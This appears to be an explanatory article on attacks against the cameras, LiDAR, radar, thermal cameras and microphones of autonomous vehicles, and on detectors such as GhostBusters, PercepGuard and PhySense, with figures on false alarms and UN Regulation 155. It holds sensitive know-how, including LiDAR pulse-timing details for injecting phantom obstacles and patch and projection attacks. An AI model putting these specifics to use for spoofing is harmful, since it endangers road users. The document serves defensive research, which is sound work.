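# Detecting attacks on the cameras, microphones, thermal cameras, LiDAR and radar of autonomous vehicles and robots

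## How the sensors measure, where attacks enter, and how a detector is judged

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones rely on sensors to navigate. Cameras, laser scanners, radars and microphones turn light, radio waves and sound into numbers. A chain of programs called the perception stack then turns these numbers into a list of objects with their positions and motion. The vehicle uses this list to decide whether to brake or keep driving. Anyone who can falsify the measurements can therefore make a car stop on a clear road or drive into an obstacle, without breaking into its computers.

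Security researchers have studied such attacks for years, mostly in laboratories and on test tracks. The survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 121 papers and sorted the proposed defences into seven families. Many of those defences are detectors, which are programs or circuits meant to raise an alarm when someone has falsified a measurement. Most detectors look for some physical detail that the attacker failed to fake, so it helps to know what each sensor measures.

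### What the sensors measure

According to *SoK*, a survey of flaws in sensor hardware (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a sensor usually has a transducer that converts light, sound or another stimulus into a weak electrical signal, circuits that amplify, filter and digitize the signal, and an interface that passes on the data. Real components also respond to stimuli in ways their designers did not intend. If a signal is too strong for the circuit, every stimulus above the limit gives the same maximum reading (saturation). If a signal changes too fast for the sampling rate, the circuit records it as a slower one (aliasing). For example, a circuit that takes 48,000 samples a second records a 47 kHz tone as a 1 kHz tone if its filters let the tone through. A sensor can also respond to the wrong kind of stimulus. Modulated laser light, for instance, warms and moves parts of a microphone, which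 records the movement as sound.

A camera records the light that reaches each pixel through the lens, most of it reflected from surfaces in the scene. The image captures the light's direction, brightness and colour, but not the distance to the surfaces. With a single camera, a learned model has to infer distance from size, perspective and context. A good picture of a person can produce nearly the same pixels as a real person.

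LiDAR (light detection and ranging) supplies the missing distance. The sensor fires short infrared laser pulses and times the echoes. With *c* for the speed of light and *t* for the time between pulse and echo,

range = c·t/2,

where the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. Light covers about 0.3 m in a nanosecond, so an echo after 200 ns puts the surface 30 m away. Delay that echo by another 100 ns and the reading grows by 15 m. A full scan collects thousands of such points into a point cloud. Nothing in the formula depends on who sent the light. Unless the sensor marks its own pulses in some way, a stranger's pulse that arrives at the right moment counts as an echo.

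Automotive radar also measures distance from an echo's delay, but it does not time pulses directly. It transmits a chirp, a radio tone whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies grows with the object's distance. Small shifts in the echo from one chirp to the next give the object's speed, and small differences in the echo between neighbouring antennas give its direction. Radar works well in fog and rain, but its resolution is low.

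A thermal camera detects the longer-wavelength infrared radiation that objects at everyday temperatures emit. It needs no lamp, which makes it useful for finding people at night. Each pixel measures a mixture of the heat radiation a surface emits and the heat radiation it reflects from its surroundings, in proportions that depend on the material. Bare metal emits little and reflects a lot, while skin and most cloth do the opposite. Two surfaces at the same temperature can therefore look quite different, and a suitable covering can make a warm person resemble the cool wall behind them.

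Pressure waves move a microphone's membrane. Xiao and colleagues give the intended frequency range as 20 Hz to 20 kHz, roughly that of human hearing, but the membrane also responds to ultrasound. The microphone's amplifier is slightly nonlinear, so its output for an input *x* contains a small term in *x*² as well as one proportional to *x*. Squaring a mixture of two tones creates a tone at the difference of their frequencies. Two inaudible tones at 40 and 41 kHz therefore produce an audible 1 kHz tone in the recording.

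### From a measurement to the brakes

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) divide driving software into perception, planning and control. They point out that each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct. In the perception stage, a learned model draws a box around each object it recognises and attaches a label and a confidence score. A tracker then links the boxes from successive scans into tracks, commonly with a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. The difference between the measured and predicted values is the residual, and a large residual is about the simplest sign of trouble a detector can use. Another module extends the tracks a few seconds ahead. The planner picks a path and a speed that avoid the objects' predicted positions, and the controllers turn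 the plan into steering and braking.

Vehicles with several kinds of sensor combine the data somewhere along this chain, a step called sensor fusion. Early fusion merges raw data, for example by projecting the LiDAR points onto the camera image before any model looks for objects. Late fusion detects objects separately in each sensor's data, then pairs up the resulting boxes when they overlap enough. Either way, an attacker who deletes a car from the LiDAR data may fail because the camera still shows it. Of the 59 relevant attacks in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers had tested only 4 on systems that use fusion.

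Zhang and colleagues trace a false reading from the sensor to the planner. Laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR create a phantom, an object that the perception stack reports but that isn't there. A phantom directly in front of the car would cause braking at once, but faking an object closer than 5 m is hard against modern sensors, because a real object at that range returns a dense cloud of points. A phantom farther away is easier to produce. If it moves and persists over many scans, it acquires a track, the prediction module extends the track into the car's path, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

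The same stages also absorb errors. A tracker tolerates an object that goes missing for a scan or two, so an attacker who wants to hide a car has to keep hiding it. Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, smooths each object's path before predicting and makes no prediction for objects that barely move. Zhang and colleagues note that this would block a published attack that depended on a false forecast for a parked car. But small errors sometimes grow. In a trial on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history and started a new track that was too short to predict from, so the planner would have had no forecast for the car.

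### Where an attack enters

In a signal injection attack, the attacker sends light, radio waves or sound into the sensor's transducer so that the sensor records something that is not there. The attacker needs equipment within range of the vehicle and usually has to aim it at a moving target. The equipment also has to reproduce the sensor's behaviour, such as the timing of its pulses, and a detector can exploit that requirement.

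Adversarial objects enter one step earlier, in the scene. They are physical objects, such as a printed patch on a sign or an oddly shaped box on the road, designed to cause errors in a learned model. The sensor records them correctly and only the model's output is wrong, so a detector has to examine the content of the data; checking the sensor's electronics will find nothing. These objects are also hard to design, because their pattern or shape is fixed in advance while the vehicle's distance, viewing angle and lighting keep changing.

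A passive reflector attack also puts something into the scene, but it targets the signal's path rather than the model. The attacker emits no signal and instead uses a mirror, tag or mat to redirect the sensor's own laser light or radio waves. Marking the pulses does not help, because the returning echoes are real and still carry the marks.

Digital tampering changes the data after the sensor has recorded it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, describe an attack that intercepts camera data before the robot's operating system processes it. Such an attack leaves no physical trace, and the natural protection is ordinary computer security, such as cryptographic checks on the data. Researchers also often test attacks digitally because it is easier. Of the 29 attacks on machine vision that Li and colleagues tabulate, 15 alter pixels in software and 14 alter something in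 the physical world. An attack that works on a data file may fail in the physical world because of glare, vibration or bad aim. Zhang and colleagues criticise LiDAR studies that optimised a false point cloud in simulation without showing that a real laser could produce it.

The table below compares the five sensors. The camera, LiDAR and radar entries draw mainly on Zhang and colleagues, and the microphone entries mainly on Xiao and colleagues. The thermal camera entries follow from how that camera measures.

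| Sensor | Attack channel | What the attacker must control | Typical false result | Physical trace for a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Projected or laser light; printed patches | How the pattern looks as distance, angle and lighting change | Phantom figure, misread sign, missed vehicle | Flat picture where a solid object should stand; object out of keeping with the scene; detections that flicker between frames |
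| LiDAR | Laser pulses; mirrors; shaped objects | Timing and aim of the pulses, or position and angle of the surface | Phantom car, or a real object missing from the point cloud | Points that cast no shadow on what lies behind them; pulses that do not follow the sensor's changes of timing |
| Radar | Radio signals; reflective tags and patches | Chirp timing and slope, signal strength, placement of the tag | Object at a false distance, direction or speed | Echoes that do not follow a changed chirp; a distance that changes at a different rate from the measured speed |
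| Thermal camera | Coverings and heat sources that alter the pattern of warmth | Temperature and reflectivity of the surface against its background | Missed person | Cold gaps inside a warm outline; a person in the ordinary image and none in the thermal one |
| Microphone | Ultrasound; modulated laser light; loudspeakers | Frequency, strength and aim | Command nobody spoke, false siren | Distortion from the squared term; a sound at one microphone and not at its neighbour |

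Detecting most of the traces in the last column takes a consistency check, a detector that raises an alarm when measurements contradict physics, earlier measurements or another sensor. The entries about changed timing and changed chirps refer to challenge-response, in which the sensor varies its own signal unpredictably and tests whether the echoes change to match. This detects an injected signal prepared for the old pattern, but it misses a mirror, which reflects the varied signal.

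### Detection is not the same as robustness

Zhang and colleagues list consistency checks separately from improvements to the learned models. The two are easy to confuse because papers often evaluate them on the same attacks. Developers make a model robust by training it on attacked examples, redesigning it or smoothing its inputs, so that it returns the right answer despite the attack. If this works, the car drives on correctly and nobody learns that an attack took place. A detector, such as a consistency check, reports that something is wrong but may leave the wrong answer in place. Someone must then decide whether the vehicle should ignore one sensor, slow down, stop or call a human. That decision is a large part of the problem, because stopping in a live lane is itself dangerous.

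Three figures describe how well a detector performs. Recall is the share of attacks, or of attacked data points, that it finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of unattacked inputs on which it raises an alarm. For example, if 100 of 1,000 scans are attacked, and a detector raises an alarm on 95 of the attacked scans and 9 of the clean ones, its recall is 95/100, or 95%, its precision is 95/104, or 91%, and its false positive rate is 9/900, or 1%. Nearly every detector raises an alarm when some number, such as a residual, exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold increases both recall and the false positive rate.

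A detector's recall means different things depending on whether it is measured per false point or per attack. A detector that finds 90% of the false points in a LiDAR scan may catch every phantom car, because a car consists of many points, or it may leave enough of them for the model to detect a car anyway. A detector with a recall of 90% per attack misses one attack in ten.

All of these figures apply only to the attacks tested. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to pass it, which usually lowers recall, occasionally to almost zero. In satellite positioning, for example, a sudden jump in position produces a large residual and triggers an alarm, so attackers start with a small error and increase it gradually. As Zhang and colleagues describe, the filter that fuses the position with other sensors accepts each small step. A study that reports only attacks designed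 before the detector existed leaves out these harder attacks.

Tests on recorded data also differ from tests in driving. Many experiments feed stored scans to the software and count detections. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated vehicle drives on the perception output, so it can brake or crash, and its actions affect the next scan. Zhang and colleagues argue that a successful attack on one component is weak evidence of harm to the whole system. This caution also applies to their own demonstrations, including one in which a car is relabelled as a motorcycle, because they ran on a stored dataset. Zhang and colleagues present them as proofs of concept.

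### What a false alarm rate means on the road

Even a false positive rate of 0.1% produces frequent false alarms. A sensor that delivers 10 scans a second delivers 36,000 an hour, so a detector that checks every scan would raise about 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. A vehicle can't brake for each of them, and a remote operator would stop taking them seriously.

Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less than it would if false alarms were independent. In that case, the chance of three in succession would be 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, and the car would produce such a run about once in 28,000 hours of driving. But false alarms cluster because their causes, such as dirt on a lens or a wet road, last longer than a tenth of a second and are still there in the next scan. Euro NCAP (2025), which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, expects sensors to deteriorate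 with age or damage and to become blocked in bad weather.

Suppose that after one false alarm, the next scan has a 50% chance of raising another. The detector still produces 36 false alarms an hour, but they now arrive in about 18 bursts with an average length of two scans. A quarter of the bursts last three scans or longer, which gives four or five confirmed false alarms an hour. If false alarms were independent, there would be one confirmed false alarm in several years of continuous driving. The 50% is only an illustration, and the true value depends on the sensor, the detector and the weather. Papers that report only a false positive rate per scan, without describing how false alarms cluster, don't give enough information for this calculation. Waiting for two extra scans also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 6 m.

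Small test sets also make it hard to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms in 10,000 clean scans, which is less than 17 minutes of driving. By a standard rule of thumb, zero events in *n* independent trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 3/*n*. Here that is 0.03%, or about 11 false alarms an hour. To support a claim of one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a developer would need roughly 3,000 hours of clean driving without an alarm, and more if the alarms cluster.

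Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so a developer needs to know the attack rate to interpret an alarm. In a test set where half the scans are attacked, a detector with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate has a precision of 99.9%. In traffic where an attacker corrupts one scan in a million, only about one in a thousand of the same detector's alarms is real.

### Attacks on record

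It is an open question whether anyone has maliciously falsified the sensor readings of a vehicle in ordinary traffic. The surveys do not settle it because they cover research papers rather than incidents. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but this figure does not measure attacks.

The attacks reported in the news are cruder. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes people in San Francisco who step in front of the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, because the cars will not move while a person stands too close. In one case in January, a man punched the windows for six minutes with three passengers inside, and the car drove off once he had moved far enough away. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For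 Months*, reports that police suspect one man of attacking the company's cars about 30 times, in some cases blocking them with traffic cones and his own Toyota before throwing eggs. In both accounts the sensors correctly detected real people and objects, and the software responded as its designers intended.

These cases still matter for detectors because they show people exploiting a vehicle's cautious response to a true reading. If a car stopped on every alarm, people could also stop it by setting off the detector. The lack of recorded attacks also proves less than it might seem to, because an attack that causes one unexplained braking looks like a fault. Without stored sensor data, an investigator would have little evidence to tell the two apart.

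### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

Manufacturers in many countries are legally required to monitor their vehicles for attacks. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the cybersecurity conditions under which authorities approve a type of road vehicle for sale. The manufacturer must equip vehicles of that type with measures to "detect and prevent cyber-attacks" and must provide data for analyzing attempted and successful attacks. It must continue monitoring vehicles after customers register them, and must be able to find attacks in vehicle data and logs. At least once a year, it must report the results to the authority, including any new attacks, and confirm that the protections still work. If the reports are inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate on which approvals depend. A model that resists attacks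 but raises no alarm may not satisfy these duties, because the manufacturer would have no detected attacks to report.

The regulation covers sensor manipulation briefly. Its annex of threats that every manufacturer must consider includes "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. The annex does not mention cameras, LiDAR or radar. For these threats it lists security controls for systems with remote access and measures against unauthorised access, which are better suited to protecting a telematics unit from hacking than a sensor from a roadside laser. A remark on a neighbouring threat is closer to the research literature and suggests correlating data from different sources to counter sensor manipulation. Where a listed countermeasure does not fit, the manufacturer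 must find another that does. The regulation defines "threat" and "vulnerability" but not "cyber-attack", so whether a printed patch or a mirror counts as one is open to interpretation.

An amendment in force since January 2024 was meant to improve the regulation's explanations and examples of spoofing threats (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023). *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the British approval body VCA, describes enforcement as audit-based. Manufacturers submit their management systems for assessment, and the agency interviews the people involved. Authorities must also test a sample vehicle to check whether the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. The regulation sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate. Each national authority chooses its own "minimum performance levels" and must share its choice with the others through a secure database.

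## Camera: projected figures and printed patches

A camera doesn't measure distance, so a good picture of a pedestrian may pass for a real one. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested this on two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630. The Tesla can steer and brake by itself under a driver's supervision, while the Mobileye is a camera unit that only issues warnings. Both reacted to pictures as if they were real objects.

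### What the cars did

Nassi and colleagues projected a pedestrian onto the surface of a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it with cruise control set to 18 mph (29 km/h). The dashboard showed an obstacle and the car braked to 14 mph. The Tesla also had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, but there was nothing solid for them to detect. The researchers suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and acts on camera detections even when no other sensor confirms them.

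The team then measured how briefly a picture could appear and still be recognised by the car. A projector running at 24 frames a second showed a stop sign on a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla, for between one frame (about 41 ms) and one second. The car recognised every sign that stayed visible for more than 416 ms, or ten frames.

For the last demonstration, the researchers put a 42-inch television on a campus road as a stand-in for a digital billboard and hid a stop sign in the corner of an advertisement. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. Accounts differ on how long the sign was visible. The team's project page gives 125 ms, while a later article by the same researchers gives 500 ms. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), summarising a *Wired* article, gives 0.42 s for the Tesla and 0.125 s for the Mobileye. Most likely, 125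 ms was enough for the Mobileye and the Tesla needed closer to half a second, though a driver could easily miss a sign shown for either length of time.

A projection also leaves no physical evidence. The team reported its results to Tesla and Mobileye before publication.

### GhostBusters: judging light, surface, context and depth

Nassi and colleagues also built a detector, GhostBusters, that uses only the camera image. An ordinary object detector finds a road sign in the frame. GhostBusters crops the sign with its surroundings and passes different versions of the crop to four small neural networks.

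The light network receives only the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a painted one. The surface network receives the sign in full colour and learns to recognise bricks or leaves showing through it. The context network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out and predicts whether a sign belongs there, as it would at the top of a signpost but not in the middle of the road.

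The depth network receives the optical flow, which is how far each image point has moved since the previous frame. As a car drives forward, nearby things shift further across the image than distant ones. A real sign in front of a hedge therefore moves relative to the hedge, while a sign projected onto the hedge moves with it.

A fifth network combines the internal activations of the other four, which carry more detail than four yes-or-no answers, and classifies the sign as real or phantom. The whole check takes 1.2 ms per sign on a desktop graphics card.

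The images used to train and test GhostBusters came from night drives through city streets with a dashcam and from drives past phantoms projected onto nine different surfaces. On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters had a recall of 99.4% with no false positives. A single network trained on the same images had a recall of 97.6%. Phantoms fooled seven published sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time when the detectors were unprotected. Adding GhostBusters reduced the average to below 1%.

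The zero false-positive result is weaker evidence than it appears because the researchers chose the threshold that produced it. Even if all 5,108 test images had been clean, zero false positives would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.06%. The images showed only road signs at night, so the figures do not cover projected pedestrians. All the phantoms were also projections, whereas a stop sign on a bright television, like the one that stopped the Tesla, has no bricks or leaves showing through it.

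The team tested adaptive attacks by running eight published methods with full knowledge of the networks. The combined detector was on average more than 50 percentage points more accurate than its individual members. Attackers also face physical obstacles, because headlights wash out a projection and a surface smooth enough to avoid telltale texture may be available only where no sign would stand. These are good reasons to expect some resistance, but the researchers did not report testing it by projecting an optimised phantom at a moving car.

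### Printed patches, infrared light and lasers

A projected pedestrian works as an attack because it looks like a pedestrian to both people and the model. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes the same point about fake lane lines, which a projector casts onto a test track five seconds into the car's run. The lines exploit the model's intended behavior of following lane markings.

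An adversarial patch instead exploits a flaw in the model. The attacker uses an optimisation program to find a pattern that changes the model's output, often one that looks like coloured noise. The printed patch works in sunlight and needs no power, but someone has to attach it to the target, where it stays as evidence. GhostBusters is poorly suited to finding patches. A patch on the back of a car, for example, reflects light like any other paper and moves with a solid object that belongs on the road, so its light, depth and context are all normal.

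*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attacker who breaks into a computer network and hides a road sign in an advertisement before it is printed. Driver-assistance cameras then detect the sign on a bus or billboard. Like a projection, the printed advertisement shows a picture of a sign, but the attacker needs no equipment at the roadside.

Attackers can also shine light directly into the lens. An infrared lamp may add a bright spot to the image, because many camera chips respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Many cameras also have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row, so a laser that flickers at a suitable rate tints some rows but not others. *PaniCar* (2025), a paper on how emergency-vehicle lights affect driver assistance, cites a 2021 study of attacks with invisible light and a 2022 study of laser attacks on traffic-light recognition. Attackers can also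 use sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser.

Because attackers can corrupt an image in so many ways, some researchers check whether the perception stack's output is physically plausible instead of examining the image for signs of tampering.

### Does the object move like its label?

Suppose a camera has a focal length *f* of 1,000 pixels. An object of height *H* at distance *Z* then appears

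h = f·H/Z

pixels tall. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall at 20 m is 1,000 × 1.7/20 = 85 pixels tall. If the vehicle drives towards a standing pedestrian at 10 m/s, the distance shrinks to 10 m after one second and the box around the pedestrian grows to 170 pixels.

If the box instead stays at 85 pixels, the distance has stayed at 20 m, so the "pedestrian" must be moving forward at the same speed as the vehicle, 10 m/s (36 km/h). That is about the pace of a world-class sprinter, and a car in the same lane is a far better explanation. This speed estimate doesn't depend on the assumed height, because a box of constant height means a constant distance whatever the object's true size. The check does require the vehicle's own speed, because the box would also stay at 85 pixels for a person standing in front of a stationary car.

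In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues turned this idea into a detector named PercepGuard. For each tracked object, it takes the sequence of bounding boxes, each described by its centre, height and width. A recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary with every new box, predicts the object's class from this sequence alone, without using the pixels. PercepGuard raises an alarm when this prediction differs from the object detector's label.

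The researchers trained the network on the bicycles, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks in BDD100K, a collection of dashcam videos. It wrongly flagged 5% of unattacked objects, which is a high false positive rate for a vehicle in traffic. A car that tracks 20 objects at once would flag one of them by mistake on average.

Five frames were enough for a decision. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 s at 30 frames a second, but their videos had only five frames a second, so the five frames covered about 0.8 s. In the example above, the standing pedestrian's box would grow from 85 to 142 pixels in 0.8 s, but only to 93 pixels in 0.17 s. Ordinary jitter in the boxes could hide much of that 8-pixel change.

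The attacks used patches computed to make YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, label a car as a person. The adaptive attacker also optimised the patch to change the shape and position of the boxes, so that the track would look like a pedestrian's. A second version of PercepGuard also gave the network the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed. The table gives the recall for each combination. The tests with boxes alone used BDD100K, and those with speeds used the Carla driving simulator. The camera images were 416 × 416 pixels.

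| Attacker | PercepGuard's input | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector, patches of 20×20 to 60×60 pixels | Boxes | 99.6–100% |
| Adaptive, 20×20 patch | Boxes | 98.7% |
| Adaptive, 60×60 patch | Boxes | 85.7% |
| Adaptive, projection over most of the scene | Boxes | 42.4% |
| Adaptive, 60×60 patch | Boxes and speeds | 99.4% |
| Adaptive, projection over most of the scene | Boxes and speeds | 96.9% |
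| Adaptive, 60×60 patch and falsified speed sensor | Boxes and speeds | 85.3% |
| Adaptive, 60×60 patch, falsified speed sensor and LiDAR | Boxes and speeds | 72.7% |

When the detector uses only boxes, an attacker who can alter most of the scene evades it more than half the time. Adding the vehicle's own speed restores most of the lost recall because, as in the example, it rules out the possibility that the car is standing still. Falsifying that speed as well is difficult, because the published attack on wheel-speed sensors requires equipment within a few centimetres of the vehicle. But if an attacker controls all three sensors, recall is lower than with boxes alone, because the extra inputs give the attacker more to manipulate.

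Man and colleagues also tested PercepGuard on the road. They mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a truck, or projected patterns from the following car, and recorded the results with a dashcam in a parking garage and on a campus street. They could test outdoors only at night because sunlight washed out both the monitor and the projector. They estimated that evading the detector with a projection in daylight would require a 75,000-lumen projector, which costs about $375,000 used.

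PercepGuard detected 43 of the 45 successful attacks. In both misses, the vehicles were moving at 2 mph (0.9 m/s), a normal walking speed. With only 45 trials, the true recall could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

### Independent tests of PercepGuard

Other researchers measured worse results for PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 sequences in which a patch caused cars to be classified as pedestrians. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.781. A detector with 99% recall and a 5% false positive rate would score about 0.97 on equal numbers of attacked and clean sequences. The study's own defence, which adds patches to the image to counteract the attacker's, scored between 0.812 and 0.834.

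*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that PercepGuard had a recall of 95.9%, close to the original result, but a false positive rate of 23.3%. The paper gives two explanations. A physical attack rarely works in every frame, so the object disappears from some frames and seems to jump between positions, which PercepGuard registers as high speed. The network also tended to classify everything as a vehicle, including real pedestrians and cyclists. Both teams were promoting a competing defence, so their findings call for some caution, but the explanation about missing frames would apply to any detector that relies on smooth tracks.

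Motion also cannot reveal a wrong label when the correct label describes something that moves the same way. PercepGuard can catch a car labelled as a person because cars and people move differently. But a stop sign and a speed-limit sign both stand still, and a traffic light keeps its size and position when a laser turns it from red to green.

### Adding size, texture and the behaviour of other road users

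Yu and colleagues' detector, PhySense, uses more kinds of evidence. It estimates a three-dimensional box for each object from the camera image, which gives the object's size, position, speed and acceleration. It then uses these properties to infer what the object is likely to be.

PhySense applies Bayes' rule to size, so the probability of a class given a measured length is proportional to how common the class is, multiplied by how often its members have that length. It checks texture by sampling eight small regions of the object and comparing their fine patterns with those of metal, cloth and other typical surfaces. Another network classifies the object's behaviour, such as turning or changing lanes, and fixed rules discard any behaviour that contradicts the measured motion.

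The last kind of evidence is the behavior of other road users, which an attacker who controls only the patch cannot change. For example, if a patch makes the detector classify a car as a pedestrian, the driver behind still sees a car and keeps a normal following distance.

PhySense represents the scene as a graph, with objects as nodes and interactions as links. It looks for the set of labels that best fits all the evidence, using weights learned for each class. If a label differs from the object detector's, PhySense treats the difference as an attack and proposes its own label as a correction the vehicle can use.

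Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on nearly 54,000 object sequences from two recorded driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, and from the Carla simulator. Recall was at least 99.6% on all three. The false positive rate was about 5% on nuScenes and Carla and zero on KITTI. PhySense restored the correct label in at least 98% of cases, and most of its mistakes confused cars with trucks, which a vehicle would react to in much the same way. Processing took 0.037 s on average, a delay that shifted the vehicle's path by less than 3 cm in simulation.

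The ablation tests, in which the researchers removed one kind of evidence at a time, support combining the different kinds. Without size, the share of corrected labels fell from 98.3% to 70.2%, and without interactions it fell to 88.6%. On nuScenes, the researchers report a false negative rate above 5% alongside a recall above 99.6%, which is puzzling because both are supposed to describe missed attacks.

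Yu and colleagues claim only that PhySense "raises the bar" for adaptive attackers and admit that it is not bulletproof. More evidence greatly improved the corrections, but the 5% false positive rate is no better than the one Man and colleagues reported for PercepGuard.

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses spatio-temporal consistency to detect sensor spoofing in general, testing whether objects are in plausible places at plausible times. This test can also apply to phantoms, whereas PercepGuard and PhySense focus on real objects with wrong labels. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an object's parts fit its label. An object labelled "person", for example, should have a head, arms and legs that move as a human body does. Adaptive attackers needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking.

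### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most damaging result for track-based detection comes from camera-guided drones that follow a person or vehicle. *FlyTrap* (2025) presents an attack that draws such a drone closer to its target. The adaptive version of the attack reduced PercepGuard's recall to 2.8% on average. This is below the 5% false positive rate reported for clean data, so an alarm would not be evidence of an attack. PercepGuard was designed to catch false labels on road users, whereas *FlyTrap* falsifies distance. Still, the result shows that a recall of 99% against one kind of adaptive attack may not carry over to another.

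VOGUES raised alarms more often under the same attack than in clean tracking. *FlyTrap* attributes this to the attack's failure to fool the object detector consistently across frames and videos. A more consistent attack might therefore evade VOGUES too. The test used a reconstruction of part of VOGUES because its designers had not released the model that checks body poses.

*PHANTOM* (2025) attacks cameras with anamorphic art, which is distorted so that it forms a convincing picture only from a particular viewpoint. The study claims a success rate above 90% against several object detectors in varied weather and lighting, without access to the models' internals. It also claims that false detections slow communication between connected cars, raising the peak age of the information they exchange by up to 89%.

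It is much less clear whether attacks like these work on current commercial cars. The Tesla tests from 2020 used hardware versions 2.5 and 3, and cannot show how today's software responds. An attack's success against a research model is weak evidence that it would work on a commercial car. PercepGuard and PhySense were both developed around YOLOv3, a model from 2018. Yu and colleagues drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours of road tests, but the perception software they protected was YOLOv3, not Tesla's own. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 attack studies published between 2019 and 2025 and named limited real-world testing as one of the field's main gaps. Their own demonstration, which combined infrared and LiDAR phantoms, was a simulation.

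Language models can also check whether a scene makes sense. PromptLayer's *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* summarises HUDSON, a system that turns the perception output into a written account of events and asks a language model to look for contradictions, such as a pedestrian whose position jumps across the street between two frames. With GPT-4, a 2023 model, HUDSON reportedly detected 83% of attacks and navigated successfully in 86% of cases.

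PromptLayer sells software for working with language models, and its summary is weaker evidence than the research itself. If the 83% figure is accurate, it is below the recall that PercepGuard and PhySense achieved in their designers' tests, although the attacks were different. HUDSON also reasons about a text description, so it won't catch an error that leaves the description plausible, such as a stop sign reported as a speed-limit sign. A vision-language model, which takes the image as input, could in principle notice the patch on the sign, but it would have to do so within a fraction of a second and without flagging harmless stickers and advertisements.

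## LiDAR: a false car made by injected laser pulses

An attacker can create a phantom object by sending light pulses that the LiDAR sensor registers as echoes of its own. A picture of a pedestrian on the road can cause a false detection in a camera system but not in LiDAR, because LiDAR measures distance directly.

### How a timed pulse becomes a point

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues injected false points into a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating sensor with 16 vertically stacked lasers. The lasers fire one after another, 2.304 µs apart. After each pulse, the sensor accepts light for about 667 ns, the time light needs to travel 100 m and back. To create a point at 6 m, the false pulse must arrive 40 ns after the sensor fires, and an error of 1 ns moves the point by 15 cm.

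Timing also determines the point's direction, because the sensor assigns each echo to the laser that fired last and to the sensor's angle of rotation at that moment. A false pulse that arrives one firing slot later appears at a different height, and one that arrives a full cycle later appears slightly further around the rotation. The firing pattern repeats exactly, so an attacker who detects one pulse can predict the next ones and place points nearer to the car than the attacker's own laser.

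The attacker's beam reaches the sensor properly only over a narrow range of angles. Cao and colleagues produced about 100 points within 8° horizontally, of which about 60 were reliable. Sun, Cao and colleagues (*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, 2020) improved the equipment and produced 200 points within 10°. A real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points and spans about 15°.

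### Why 60 points can pass for a car

In trials by Cao and colleagues, injecting points without a plan never made Apollo, Baidu's driving system, detect an obstacle. They recorded injected points indoors and added them to road scans from Apollo. They tried the recorded patterns unchanged, then at 100 different angles around the car, and then tried 100 random shapes.

The researchers then ran an optimisation program that rotated, shifted and stretched the group of points until Apollo reported an obstacle 2 to 8 m ahead. With 60 points, this worked in about 75% of 300 scans. In Apollo's simulator, one false obstacle made a car travelling at 43 km/h stop within a second, and another held a waiting car in place after the light turned green. The simulator has no vehicle physics and moves the car exactly as Apollo plans, so these results show Apollo's decisions but not how a real car would brake.

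The way Apollo prepared its data partly explains this. It flattened each scan into a grid seen from above and kept eight values per cell, such as the number of points and their maximum height. This step discarded much of the height information and merged ordinary returns from the road surface with the injected points. In one case, 20 injected points became an obstacle of 283 points. Cao and colleagues suggested filtering out the ground returns before making the grid.

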